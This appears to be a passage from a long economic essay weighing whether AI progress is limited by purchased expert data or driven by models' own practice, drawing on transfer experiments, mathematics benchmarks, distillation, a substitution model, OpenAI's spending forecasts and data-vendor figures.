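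Greenblatt's weakest reason is that human labellers mostly supply decent general judgement, not expertise that the model lacks. Plenty of people with decent judgement would work for $25 an hour, so this reason doesn't easily explain why developers pay attorneys several times as much.

Greenblatt described an experiment that would address the question. One team would post-train a model using today's best methods, internet data and a tiny amount of expert help. Another would use 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expects the first team to do quite well. But he wants Anthropic's Mythos 5 to build the training pipeline for both teams, and Mythos 5 has presumably already learned from expert data, so the team with few experts would still be using experts' work indirectly.

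### Leaving out one skill

Greenblatt's last reason is transfer from one field to another. He told Patel that a random sample of Mythos's training environments would look very different from the way people use the model. He thinks transfer and a small amount of realistic data make up the difference. Patel doubted that very much transfers, arguing that a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replied that a smart generalist with some time to practise and talk to people would do a pretty good job, because most fields are fairly shallow.

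A chess experiment gives a more precise idea of what transfer can and can't do. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models to predict the next move in a game. The models read whole games but got no training signal for replies to check, which occurs in about 7% of positions.

One of these models put 48% of its probability on moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. So it had missed the most important rule about check, that the player must get out of it. Yet it was surprisingly good at choosing among the legal replies. When there were at least two, the one it rated most likely was the player's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance. It had learned from the rest of chess what a sensible reply looks like.

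When Marosi and Antal restored the missing signal, their chess models learned the skill with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needs, or 3 to 7.5% counting some warm-up steps on other data. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty as to learn the real one, so they weren't just quick learners in general. Models that were better at the rest of chess needed less data. A 7-billion-parameter language model that had seen very little of the programming language Rust also needed little data to catch up.

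But training a model to answer one kind of check in chess didn't help it answer another. You can't block a check from a knight, because knights jump over other pieces. After training on replies to knight checks, the model put 90% of its probability on legal moves in such positions, up from 57%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the figure fell slightly, from 39% to 35%.

If expert data works in the same way, both sides are partly right. A general model might need only a small amount of a lawyer's work to become good at contracts, which would explain why developers can get so much from data that takes up so little of their budget. It might also do badly without it. Marosi and Antal found that models that lacked the signal fell further behind fully trained ones as both improved, even though catching up became easier. However, they withheld examples for a model to imitate,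 whereas much of what developers buy is rubrics and tasks.

### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is Greenblatt's best example of transfer. He writes that Anthropic doesn't seem to be hiring many mathematicians to label data, yet its models keep getting better at mathematics.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, includes 43 exceptionally difficult problems called Tier 4, some of which would take a researcher in the right field several days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of the same name scored 98% on them. In September 2026 the model solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

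FrontierMath itself is expert data that a developer bought. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and can see the solutions to all except a holdout set. OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Mathematicians reportedly got between $300 and $1,000 per problem, so their fees for 300 problems would have been $90,000 to $300,000. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

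In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Patel counts hundreds of other important results that mathematicians had tried to reach for decades. These problems were open, so no expert could have sold OpenAI a worked solution to any of them. Having seen the answers could in principle explain a high score on a benchmark, but it can't explain these results.

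When a model solves an open problem, experts could still have sold its developer a lot of practice problems, and they could have guided the model as it worked. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose how much mathematicians guided the model. They gave five AI models 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with no human guidance and $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. Two solutions is still impressive, because Bloom had picked the problems for their difficulty and $300 is a small budget for research.

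Job adverts show that AI developers pay for expert mathematics. Mercor's *Mathematics PhD Student / Postdoc / Recent Graduate* offers $60 to $85 an hour for original graduate-level problems, on behalf of an unnamed leading AI developer. xAI has advertised for an *Applied Math Tutor* to join its own staff, preferring candidates with a doctorate and published papers. In the summer of 2026, OpenTrain's *Mathematics Research Collaborator* page listed similar work at up to $90 an hour, including writing proofs for the proof checker Lean.

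None of this shows how much they bought, and buying a lot wouldn't take much money. If a developer spent $10 million a year on mathematicians at $127 an hour, it would get about 79,000 hours of work. If a good problem with a solution takes five hours, that's nearly 16,000 problems, compared with the 26,000 that DeepSeek collected from exams and competitions for R1-Zero. The purchase would be between 1% and 4% of the data bill assumed for OpenAI, and outsiders would never notice it. So AI's success in mathematics doesn't show that developers managed without paid mathematicians. It does fit Greenblatt's estimate, though, because his $100 million would cover that spending ten times over.

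The areas of mathematics in which models do best might be more informative than their overall ability. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that models are better in some areas, such as optimisation. His sense is that OpenAI has experts in that area who have generated a lot of data and used their knowledge to guide the models. That would support Patel. But Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Models are much better at proving things, and a proof checker can grade a proof but not a question. This suggests that easy, reliable grading matters more than the number of mathematicians a developer hires.

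If progress depends on grading, mathematics is a poor guide to law or medicine, where a program can seldom check the results. Progress is uneven even between mathematics and programming, which both have good graders. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra has the highest mathematics score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, at 170, but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. If all progress were general, the same model should lead in both. The gap is small and could come from differences in purchased data, computing or the skill of the people who designed the training.

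### Copying data through a model's answers

Patel has another argument for the importance of data, based on open models, whose weights anyone can download. These models are only slightly behind the best closed ones. Their developers can collect a stronger model's answers and train on them, which is called distillation. This gives them a version of the rival's data, but not its data centre or training code. Patel infers that if distillation is enough to keep up, data must be a large part of what makes the leading models good.

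A model's answers reflect much more than the data its developer bought. A student model that copies Claude's answer to the warfarin question benefits from the doctor's rubric, but also from what Claude learned in pretraining and from Claude's millions of attempts in reinforcement learning. The student doesn't have to repeat that training, and the computing for it cost Anthropic far more than the doctors did.

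Distillation saved a lot of computing long before developers paid experts billions of dollars. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's 2018 language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% as much computing to train. BERT had learned from books and Wikipedia, without paid experts. We would therefore expect distillation to produce a small lag whether the stronger model's abilities came from expert data, computing or better algorithms.

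Open developers can also keep up without copying answers from other models. Researchers publish many of their methods, and employees change jobs. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a study of 809 language models that separates the effects of computing, algorithmic progress shared across the field, and advantages specific to one company. Shared progress helps open developers even if they copy nothing. Some of them, including large Chinese developers, also buy data from the same American vendors as their competitors. These purchases fit Patel's view that data matters, but they would also mean that copying explains less of the small lag.

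The lag may also be longer than it looks. Patel told Greenblatt that Anthropic's employees were using Mythos in February 2026, but that the public didn't get it until about June. An open model that matched Mythos four months after its public release would seem to be four months behind Anthropic, but it would be eight months behind. Because a student model can't copy a model that only Anthropic's staff can use, part of that lag would come from Anthropic's decision about when to release it.

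## Which spending patterns would tell the two views apart

Data vendors' revenue has grown every year since 2024, which is consistent with two views of AI progress. In the first, human data limits progress, and models get good at a job only as fast as developers can collect knowledge from the people who do it. In the second, which is close to Silver and Sutton's, models learn mostly from their own attempts, and a shrinking share of what they learn comes from people.

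The first view predicts that developers will pay experts more, but the second also allows for this, at least for some years. A model that learns by practising needs tasks and graders, and experts write many of them. Research budgets are also growing so quickly that experts could earn more every year while becoming less important. And a developer that expected to need no experts by 2028 would still buy any tasks that paid for themselves within months.

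Spending might even rise fastest when models are close to doing whole jobs. Will DePue argues in *A Stargate for Data* that data becomes more valuable as models improve, because a small gain matters most when it takes a system from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes 90% of the time, and a developer might pay more for that improvement than for all the earlier ones.

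So total spending on experts can't show which view is right. The ratio of expert spending to computing spending is more informative, but interpreting it takes a little economics.

### Can computing replace experts?

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a formula that has a constant "elasticity of substitution", a number that measures how easily one input can replace the other. Let $H$ be hours of expert work, $C$ the amount of computing, and $Y$ the useful training that a developer gets from them:

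$$Y = \left[a\,H^{\frac{s-1}{s}} + (1-a)\,C^{\frac{s-1}{s}}\right]^{\frac{s}{s-1}}$$

Here $a$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on expert work, and $s$ is the elasticity. (At $s = 1$ the formula takes a different but related form.) If $s$ is close to zero, the developer needs expert work and computing in fixed proportions, so extra computing without extra experts is useless. If $s$ is large, the developer can swap one for the other fairly freely.

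A developer gets the most for its money when the last dollar spent on experts adds as much as the last dollar spent on computing. If an hour of expert work costs $w$ and a unit of computing costs $p$, that condition gives

$$\frac{wH}{pC} = \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{w}{p}\right)^{1-s}$$

The left side is spending on experts divided by spending on computing. If computing becomes four times cheaper relative to experts, this ratio is multiplied by $4^{1-s}$. At $s = 0.5$ it doubles, because the developer needs more expert work to make use of the added computing. At $s = 2$ it falls to a quarter, because the developer uses computing in place of experts.

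For example, take a developer that spends $1 billion on computing and $100 million on experts. Its total budget then grows fivefold, to $5.5 billion, while computing becomes four times cheaper relative to experts:

| Elasticity $s$ | Expert spending per dollar of computing | Total expert spending |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 cents | $100 million |
| 0 | 40 cents | $1,570 million |
| 0.5 | 20 cents | $920 million |
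| 1 | 10 cents | $500 million |
| 2 | 2.5 cents | $130 million |

Expert spending rises in every case. Even at $s = 2$, where computing easily replaces experts, the vendors collect about a third more than before. Someone who saw only their revenue couldn't tell which row the developer was in.

If $s$ is below 1, having a fixed number of experts eventually limits a developer's useful training, even if experts start as a small part of its budget. This doesn't happen if $s$ is above 1. Suppose a developer spends 10 cents on experts for every dollar of computing, then gets unlimited free computing but keeps the same experts. Its useful training can grow at most 11-fold if $s = 0.5$, but without limit if $s = 2$.

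DePue starts from the observation that neural networks improve when developers scale model size and data in proportion, which corresponds to an $s$ near zero. Silver and Sutton's thesis holds only if $s$ is well above 1.

The recent figures seem to favour Silver and Sutton. If OpenAI spends what it plans to, the ratio of vendors' combined revenue to OpenAI's spending on research computing will have fallen by a factor of about 2.5 between 2024 and 2026. If the price of computing relative to experts halved in that time, which is only a guess, the formula gives an $s$ of about 2.3.

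### What the model leaves out

That estimate isn't very reliable, because the model holds $a$ fixed and real training methods change it. An hour of a good task writer's time became more useful when developers learned to train on graded tasks, and probably became less useful when models learned to write passable tasks. Outside observers can't distinguish a change in $a$ from a change in prices that acts through $s$.

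The model also assumes that developers use up computing and tasks in the same way, although they pay for computing with every training run and can reuse tasks they have already bought. A developer that buys 10,000 tasks a year, each useful for two years, has 20,000 to train on. If faster progress makes tasks obsolete after one year, the developer must buy 20,000 a year to keep the same number available. Its data bill doubles even though it trains on no more human work.

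Expert hours don't have a single price either. In autumn 2025 the data vendor Labelbox expected rates for top experts to reach $150 to $250 an hour within 18 months, according to ForkLog's *Office AI*. A year later, recruiters were already advertising more than that for attorneys. But the formula needs the average price of comparable work, and nobody publishes a series of those averages. The model also assumes that developers can buy as much as they like at the going rate and adjust at once, but they order data centres a year or more ahead, so some of the 2026 computing bill reflects decisions from 2024 and 2025.

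Its most serious weakness is that "computing" includes the cost of having a model write rubrics in a lawyer's place. So $s$ may be high because developers have become good at reusing human knowledge they already have, not because they can do without it.

### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI's internal forecasts come closest to showing what a developer expects to need, and they have changed direction. PC Gamer mentions documents in which the company's data costs fall from $500 million "this year" to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The article presents the documents as new, but *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 2024) had covered them in The Information on 9 October 2024. The Decoder's contemporary account, *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*, gives the same $14 billion loss for 2026 and the same $340 million of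 cash burned, which it dates to the first half of 2024. "This year" was therefore almost certainly 2024, so the $500 million can't be used to check what developers are spending in 2026.

Neither article gives OpenAI's reason for expecting its spending to fall. PC Gamer suggests more training on AI-generated data, and The Decoder suggests less reliance on outside sources. A month earlier, OpenAI had released o1, a model trained on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Such problems were plentiful and cheap, and OpenAI may have expected them to be enough. The $500 million may also have included licensing deals with news publishers, but that wouldn't explain why the company expected to spend so little later.

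A year later OpenAI expected its spending on data to rise, not fall as it had forecast in 2024. It planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and training environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, according to ForkLog. The $8 billion is 40 times what the company had previously expected to spend on all its data at the end of the decade. Its 2024 forecast for computing was also too low, but only by about half, at $15 billion for training and research in 2026 compared with the $32 billion that OpenAI now plans for training.

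The newer data forecast looks much less dramatic when compared with spending on computing. OpenAI expected to spend just over $9 billion on training in 2025, and its $1 billion for experts and environments was equal to about 11% of that. In early 2026 it forecast nearly $440 billion for training by the end of the decade, The Decoder reports. If that total covers 2026 to 2030, subtracting the plans for 2026 and 2027 leaves an average of about $114 billion a year for the last three years. The $8 billion forecast for experts and environments would be equal to about 7% of that average. OpenAI therefore seems to expect this spending to rise eightfold but shrink relative to training spending, though the forecasts date from different months and it may have raised the $8 billion figure since.

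OpenAI expected to need less human data and then wanted more, which is some evidence that human data limits progress. But it would also have wanted more if having models practise on purchased tasks had worked better than it expected.

### Forecasts for the rest of the market

DePue, who has worked at OpenAI, expects developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. He estimates current spending through vendors at roughly $7 billion, slightly more than the known vendors seem to take in. To reach $100 billion in four years, spending would have to nearly double every year. Vendors' revenue grew by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.2 in the past year, so his forecast assumes four more years of growth near the top of that range.

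DePue's forecast also implies that the ratio of data spending to research computing spending will rise. The whole industry is estimated to spend about three times as much on research computing as OpenAI in 2026. If the same is true at the end of the decade, the industry will spend around $340 billion a year, and $100 billion of data would be 29 cents per dollar of computing, compared with between 4 and 15 cents now. DePue and OpenAI's forecasters therefore disagree about the direction of the ratio, so it is useful to watch.

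His reason is that the free supply is running out. He estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text written by people, and he thinks developers are also running short of hard tasks they can find online. He argues that better learning methods wouldn't entirely solve this, because much of what people know at work was never written down. A commenter on his essay pointed out that companies with scarce data will have a strong bargaining position. If so, part of the $100 billion could reflect higher prices rather than more human knowledge.

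Developers could make up a smaller share of Mercor's revenue without spending less. They supplied 91% of it in the first half of 2026, but Mercor expects AI startups and large companies to pay it more than developers do by 2028. It expects developers' share to fall below a third by 2030, according to 茄子. By June, developers were paying Mercor at a rate of about $1.8 billion a year. A one-third share would still be about that much in 2030 if Mercor's total revenue grew to $5.5 billion, and more if revenue grew further.

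Foody describes how the companies Mercor hopes to sell to would use experts in a similar way, by taking an open model and training it further for their own work with Mercor's evaluations and data. If many firms did this, AI developers' spending on experts could fall even though models relied on experts as much as ever. Outsiders would have to add up the purchases of thousands of companies to see that this reliance had not fallen.

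Mercor also expects its gross margin to rise from 33% to 56% by 2030. Its direct costs, mostly payments to experts, would fall from $67 to $44 of every $100 that customers pay. Vendors' revenue would then be a worse measure of expert work than it is today.

The oldest of these forecasts is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In its chapter for January 2027, a fictional developer called OpenBrain spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves doing long tasks. It also generates huge amounts of synthetic data and trains its model almost continuously with reinforcement learning. Two months later, AI copies running in three large data centres produce training data day and night. In the scenario, the models overtake people at every task during 2027.

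In this scenario, OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing in 2026. If the "billions" it pays for human recordings means $2 billion to $5 billion, it spends between 5 and 13 cents on recordings per dollar of computing, close to what developers now spend on experts and environments. The scenario therefore has a ratio like today's just before developers stop needing human experts. DePue expects something similar on a longer timescale. He thinks that once developers no longer need data, it will be "probably over for everything else too".

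Part of the scenario has come true on a small scale. In September 2025, The Information's *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs* described AI researchers recording their own work in the hope that future models could learn from it. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that developers in China will pay up to 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete recording of a piece of work. At $1,500 each, $2 billion would buy more than 1.3 million complete recordings, but there is no sign that anyone has bought that many.

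### Mathematics down, office work up

Demand by field may reveal more than total demand, because a developer that no longer needs experts in one field can stop buying data there while still buying it in others. Mathematics looks like the obvious field for demand to fall first. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said in early 2026, before models began to solve famous open problems, that "math might be shrinking".

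If developers bought less mathematics data while their models kept getting better at mathematics, that would be good evidence for the second view. But a founder told Barber and Denain that demand is lower because mathematics tasks are easy to make and don't improve other abilities as much. A developer might stop buying a kind of data because its models no longer need it, because it can make its own, or because customers won't pay for the result. We can't tell which reason applies from one interviewee's impression. Not everyone agrees that buying has slowed, either. DePue attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics partly to careful collection of training text and custom tasks.

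Programming is the clearest case of developers still buying human data in a field where models are already strong, but what they buy has changed. In early tasks, a model had to fix a bug so that certain tests passed. A founder told Barber and Denain that newer environments copy how an engineer works, with GitHub for the code, the project tracker Linear for the assignments and an editor for writing. Once the model has mastered the old task, the developer pays people to describe a larger one. If the first view is right, this spending will continue for as long as there are harder jobs to describe, whereas if the second is right, it should slow down once models can find and test their own projects.

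Office work was growing fastest. Another founder expected it to "explode this year" because developers look for work that is valuable and easy to measure. Negotiating a merger is also valuable, but it's much harder to grade than an expense report. So a boom in one field doesn't necessarily mean that models are worst at it.

AI developers still have a lot of expert data left to buy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. It counts a task as covered if at least five benchmark questions involve it. The benchmarks cover 924 tasks, about 5%, and Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Of the 36 computing and mathematics occupations, 29 have some coverage, compared with only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

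Mercor sells evaluations, so it benefits from gaps like these. It acknowledges that it left out benchmarks that models have already saturated and capped the number in each group of occupations. The tests it counted are also mostly public, whereas developers' purchases are private. Still, the list gives some idea of how much spending the first view implies. At $1,000 each, 100 training tasks for each of the 18,797 items would cost $1.9 billion, less than developers will spend on experts this year. DePue's $100 billion would buy more than 5,300 tasks per item every year. Developers would need to spend that much only if models generalised poorly, if every company's version of a job needed its own tasks, or if tasks became much more expensive.

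The map also offers a good way to test the two views. The benchmarks cover much of what lawyers do but hardly any of the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, which AI could affect about as much as lawyers' work. Developers' purchases of data may follow the same pattern. If they do, and models still improve just as quickly at the secretaries' and clerks' work, the lawyers' data has generalised or wasn't needed. If models improve only at the lawyers' work, a lack of data is probably limiting their progress on the rest.

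### From 2.5% to 41.3%

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes close to such a test, because it covers many kinds of work that developers probably didn't target one by one. It includes 240 real freelance projects in fields such as 3D animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compare the AI's work with what the professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

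In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the index. The index is scored on 230 private projects, so this is an increase from about 6 successes to about 95 in 13 months. Freelancers' clients specified the work, and the private projects can't be found by searching online, so Anthropic couldn't simply have trained on the answers.

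Such a rapid rise across varied work makes it unlikely that models learn only the exact tasks developers buy. But it doesn't show that they learned without experts. Spending on office tasks grew during the same year, and some of those tasks presumably resemble the projects in the index. Developers also spent far more on computing. Outsiders can't separate the effects of expert tasks and computing without knowing what Anthropic bought for animation or architecture.

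In the same announcement, Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, scored about 21%. Anthropic could presumably use most of its expert data for either model, so Fable's much higher score probably has more to do with its size, its computing power and how Anthropic trained it. This favours the second view only weakly, because a more powerful model may also get more out of the same expert data.

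The index is also biased because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with other people and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Graders have the least evidence for judging these jobs, and models should lag on them if the first view is right. A score of 41.3% on self-contained projects may therefore be weak evidence of how models would perform on the excluded work.

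People were also essential for scoring. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Programs couldn't yet judge this, so trained workers and subject experts assessed each result by hand. Buying the old work was cheap, with freelancers receiving an average of $41 for projects that had originally cost an average of $633.

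### Signs to watch

The table sets out what each view predicts and what evidence there is in December 2026.

| Sign | If human data limits progress | If experience drives progress | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert spending per dollar of computing | Steady or rising as computing gets cheaper | Falling | Has fallen since 2024; OpenAI's forecasts imply a further slow fall |
| Repeat purchases in mastered fields | Continue, and progress slows where they stop | Fade, while models keep improving | Perhaps fading in mathematics; continuing in programming for more realistic tasks |
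| Expert hours per task | Rise as tasks get harder | Fall as models draft tasks and graders | Typically several hours; no figures over time |
| Shift from writing to checking | Slow, with experts still writing most new material | Fast, with experts checking samples of models' work | Both kinds of work are common; the trend is unknown |
| Progress in fields with few purchases | Small | Close to that in other fields | Large gains on the Remote Labor Index, but purchases by field are secret |

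Vendors could easily publish the hours each task takes, but prices indicate them only roughly. A developer pays $127 an hour for an average Mercor expert, so a task costing $200 to $2,000 contains at most 2 to 16 hours of expert work. An attorney paid $400 an hour would cost the developer about $600 an hour, so $2,000 would cover little more than three hours. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

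More expert hours per task could be misleading, though, because longer tasks can also give the model more practice. A simulated week of accounting takes longer to write than one spreadsheet question, but the model gets far more practice from it. A better measure would be expert hours per rollout, or attempt by the model. If a task takes ten hours to write and the developer runs 320 attempts at it, as in Mechanize's estimate, each attempt requires about two minutes of expert time. If models became able to learn from 3,200 attempts at the same task, that would fall to about 11 seconds, even if the task took as long to write.

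Experts can also shift from writing to checking without any change in spending. Suppose a lawyer writes ten rubrics in 40 hours. If a model drafts them and she needs only an hour to correct each one, she can finish 40 in the same time for the same pay, so each rubric contains a quarter as much of her work. The writer in 凤凰网's article did both kinds of job within a few weeks. Mercor cancelled the project on which she wrote answers and criteria, then hired her to rate existing conversations. One person's assignments don't establish a trend, but vendors have records that could show whether there is one.

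Even then, it isn't obvious what counts as checking. 虎嗅网 relays reports that some Chinese vendors sell synthetic data with an expert's endorsement. An expert who approves a model's work without reading it adds no knowledge. But careful checking can become more important as models improve. OpenAI stopped using the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and a spot check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4%. Once a model solves most of the good questions, a large share of those left are broken, and someone who knows the field has to find them.

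The best evidence probably comes from developers' own experiments. Chinese developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy, and to train models with and without a dataset to measure its effect, according to 虎嗅网. A developer that repeated this experiment on successive models could see whether a lawyer's rubrics helped each new model more or less than the one before. None of the companies has published such a series, perhaps because it would show competitors which data is worth buying.
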